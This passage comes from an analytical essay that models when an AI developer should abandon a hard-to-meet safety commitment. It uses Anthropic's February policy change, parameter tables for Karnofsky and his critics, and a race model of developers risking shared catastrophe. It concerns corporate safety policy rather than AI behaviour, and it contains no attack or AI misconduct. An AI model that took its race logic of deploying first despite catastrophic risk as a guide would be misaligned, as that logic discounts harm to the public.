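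A safety goal meets this condition if q only falls, h only rises and the other quantities stay the same. Suppose that, starting from the table's first row, q falls by half a percentage point each quarter and h rises by half a point. The total is 2.16 now, 1.67 next quarter and 1.18 the quarter after. The organisation should wait one quarter and then drop the goal. It needn't consider longer waits, because the last quarter of any longer wait does more harm than good. Removing that quarter improves the plan, and the same argument can be repeated until the wait is one quarter.

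Another example in the chapter is a burglar who loses everything if he is caught. Suppose he steals $1,000 a night on average, with a 10 per cent risk of being caught each night. Another burglary is worthwhile until he has $9,000, because a 90 per cent chance of having $10,000 is worth $9,000 on average. He should then retire, and that remains the right choice because his savings never shrink while he stays free. An organisation is in a similar position if more people rely on its goal every quarter, because a forced reversal then does increasing damage.

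A driver looking for a parking space may not be in the monotone case. If he passes a free space, the next may be taken, so he can have good reason to stop at one moment and drive on at the next. *Learning While Searching in the Continuous-Time Parking Problem* (2026) studies a driver who also learns as he searches, and shows with numerical examples that looking one step ahead can give him the wrong answer.

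Anthropic's situation in February was only partly monotone. The danger of a forced reversal was rising as its models improved, but q could rise too, as it later did for isolated networks. Someone who thought in February that waiting a quarter was a bad bet should therefore have asked whether any good news was likely within a year or two, and before a model crossed one of the higher thresholds.

### Whose losses count

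A company will fill in the calculation with its own gains and losses, which differ from everyone else's. Suppose its numbers are those in the table's second row, where q is 3 per cent and it should drop the goal. If the safeguard would be worth 120 to the public, rather than the company's 60, the total rises from 0.79 to 2.55, and the public would want the company to wait.

A company can also wait longer than the public would want. In the first row, the company should wait. But if the harm to the public from a forced reversal were 80, because many people had relied on the protection, the total would fall to 0.20, and the public would want the company to admit the problem now. So a self-interested company can drop a goal too early because it undervalues the protection, or too late because it undervalues the harm to people who rely on it.

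Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading, so if its models caused $20 trillion of damage, shareholders would bear at most 9 per cent of it. The company acknowledges that the damage could be that large, having warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

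Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else. This is a little unfair, because a prospectus exists to inform investors. But he points out that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which under Delaware law must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He wants it to publish a "Public Risk Statement" as well. Similarly, a company with a doubtful safety goal could work through the decision twice, once with its own losses and once with the public's, and publish both analyses.

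Financial markets won't close the gap by themselves. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who account for their own possible losses from AI but ignore how their investment makes those losses more likely. In the model, they build too much, and people would be better off if all investors cut back slightly together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

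Competition can widen the gap until a company ignores even harm to itself. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers racing to deploy an AI system that can do all human mental work. The first to deploy takes the whole prize, and a failure ruins both.

Suppose deployment costs 9, the system has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and a failure would cost each developer 900. If one developer is sure the other is about to deploy, it will go first whenever the prize is worth more than 10, because it faces the same risk of failure either way. If it could choose between deploying and having nobody deploy, it would want a prize of at least 110. Counting both developers' losses raises that threshold to 210, which still leaves out the losses of everyone outside the race.

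A developer that trusts its own safety work has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its rival's system is only 80 per cent likely to be safe, it will go first even when the prize is worth nothing. Tan lists Amodei among those who reason this way.

The model assumes that the rival is certain to deploy, whether or not the company waits. It also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after the July incidents, though only for a few weeks. Even so, it shows a weakness in how a company might choose values for B and L. If the company leaves out any harm it thinks a rival would cause anyway, its numbers may be right for that company alone, but two companies that both do this can produce an outcome neither wanted.

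### What the rule does to later goals

If an organisation is known to drop goals whenever the numbers favour doing so, people will put less faith in its next goal. K covers only what people conclude from one particular reversal, so it leaves out this loss, which comes from knowing how the organisation makes decisions. The loss occurs even in years when the organisation drops nothing, because staff and suppliers are reluctant to rely on any of its goals.

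Suppose dropping a goal is better than waiting by 1.21, as in the table's second row. Suppose also that the organisation expects to set three more goals, and that being known to drop goals makes each of them worth 0.5 less. Dropping the current goal then gains 1.21 but loses 1.5, so the organisation would do better to keep it, although a calculation for that goal alone favours dropping it. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a series of sensible decisions leaves everyone worse off than a rule would.

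One remedy is to announce in advance that the organisation will drop a goal only if doing so is better than waiting by some fixed margin. With a margin of 1, it would still drop the goal in the second and third rows of the table, where dropping it is better by 1.21 and 1.31, but would keep the goal in the fourth, where the difference is 0.72. The organisation would sometimes hold a goal slightly too long, but people could rely on its goals more.

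The margin also offers some protection against self-deception. The people who do the calculation usually want a particular answer, and with numbers this uncertain they could otherwise get it by lowering q by a point. With the margin, they have to make a larger change, which an outside reviewer is more likely to notice.

### Karnofsky's numbers and his critics'

Nobody arguing over Anthropic's policy gave numbers, but what they wrote suggests some. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky calls the higher goals "not close to achievable", so his q might be 1 per cent a quarter, or about 8 per cent over two years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. If that means even odds, and if crossing a threshold would have forced a reversal, h is about 8 per cent a quarter. Karnofsky thought the old policy was doing harm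 every day, so c is high. He also expected a last-minute change to send a much worse signal, so L is well above K.

Mowshowitz and Habryka would put K much higher. Mowshowitz argues that a company suffers for walking back a promise even when it has a strong reason. But he thinks changing the policy silently just before a release would have been worse, so his L is higher still. Neither he nor Habryka expected Anthropic to meet the old requirements.

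Other critics wanted the company to wait in case its more ambitious safeguards worked. They must have thought the chance of success was worth something and the harm from keeping the goal in the meantime was modest. Those who saw the February change as a broken promise also had less reason to fear a later change, because much of the damage would come whether the company changed course in February or later.

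| | Karnofsky | Mowshowitz and Habryka | Critics who wanted to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| q, chance of success | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| h, chance of a forced reversal | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| B, gain from success | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| K, cost of an orderly reversal | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| L, cost of a forced reversal | 40 | 90 | 40 |
| c, holding cost | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total to compare with c | −1.47 | −3.22 | 5.21 |
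| Better choice | Drop | Drop | Wait |

The first two columns use very different estimates of how much trust Anthropic would lose, but they give the same timing. K has little effect on when to reverse if the organisation will almost certainly have to reverse eventually. Adding 20 to both K and L in Karnofsky's column, for example, raises the total by only 0.6. A high K is mainly an argument against having made the promise, which is why Mowshowitz could condemn the broken promise and still thank Anthropic for announcing it early.

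On these figures, Karnofsky and the critics in the last column disagree so much that neither would change their decision by accepting just one of the other's numbers. The critics would drop the goal if they accepted both his q and his c, while Karnofsky would wait only if he accepted at least three of their numbers, such as q, h and c. On his numbers, a later breakthrough would rarely justify waiting either. After a year of holding the goal, the chance of success in the next quarter would have to jump to about 50 per cent to justify the wait.

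Events since February give some evidence about h. Anthropic declared within three quarters that its AI research threshold had been met. If that would have forced a reversal under the old policy, the chance of one that soon was 22 per cent if h was 8 per cent a quarter, and 14 per cent if h was 5 per cent. This slightly favours the higher figure. The holding cost is harder to check because most of the evidence comes from people inside the company.

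Some critics would argue that companies can influence q. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that political will is partly the responsibility of the leading companies, and that Amodei could increase it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. If so, the low q a company reports may be a result of its own lobbying or silence. Williams and Freund similarly write that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes the problem is collective action.

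The calculation also assumes that the company will be forced to reverse when the goal binds. It might instead keep its promise and pause, which is the possibility that defenders of the old policy cared about most. Suppose there is an even chance that it would pause, and that a pause would be worth 20 because it would alert governments to the danger. Otherwise, the company would reverse and lose 40. Its average loss would be 10, which is no more than the loss from an orderly reversal in the first table, so the danger term disappears. In that table's third row, where h is 10 per cent, the total rises from 0.69 to 3.63 and the company should wait.

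Karnofsky would give a pause a much lower value, because he expected that pausing in the present political climate would make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist". Williams and Freund would put the probability of a pause well below 50%.

A long pause has probably become less likely since February. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will fall behind its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it won't slow development unilaterally. After telling shareholders this, a company would find it very hard to pause by itself, whether or not it had promised to.
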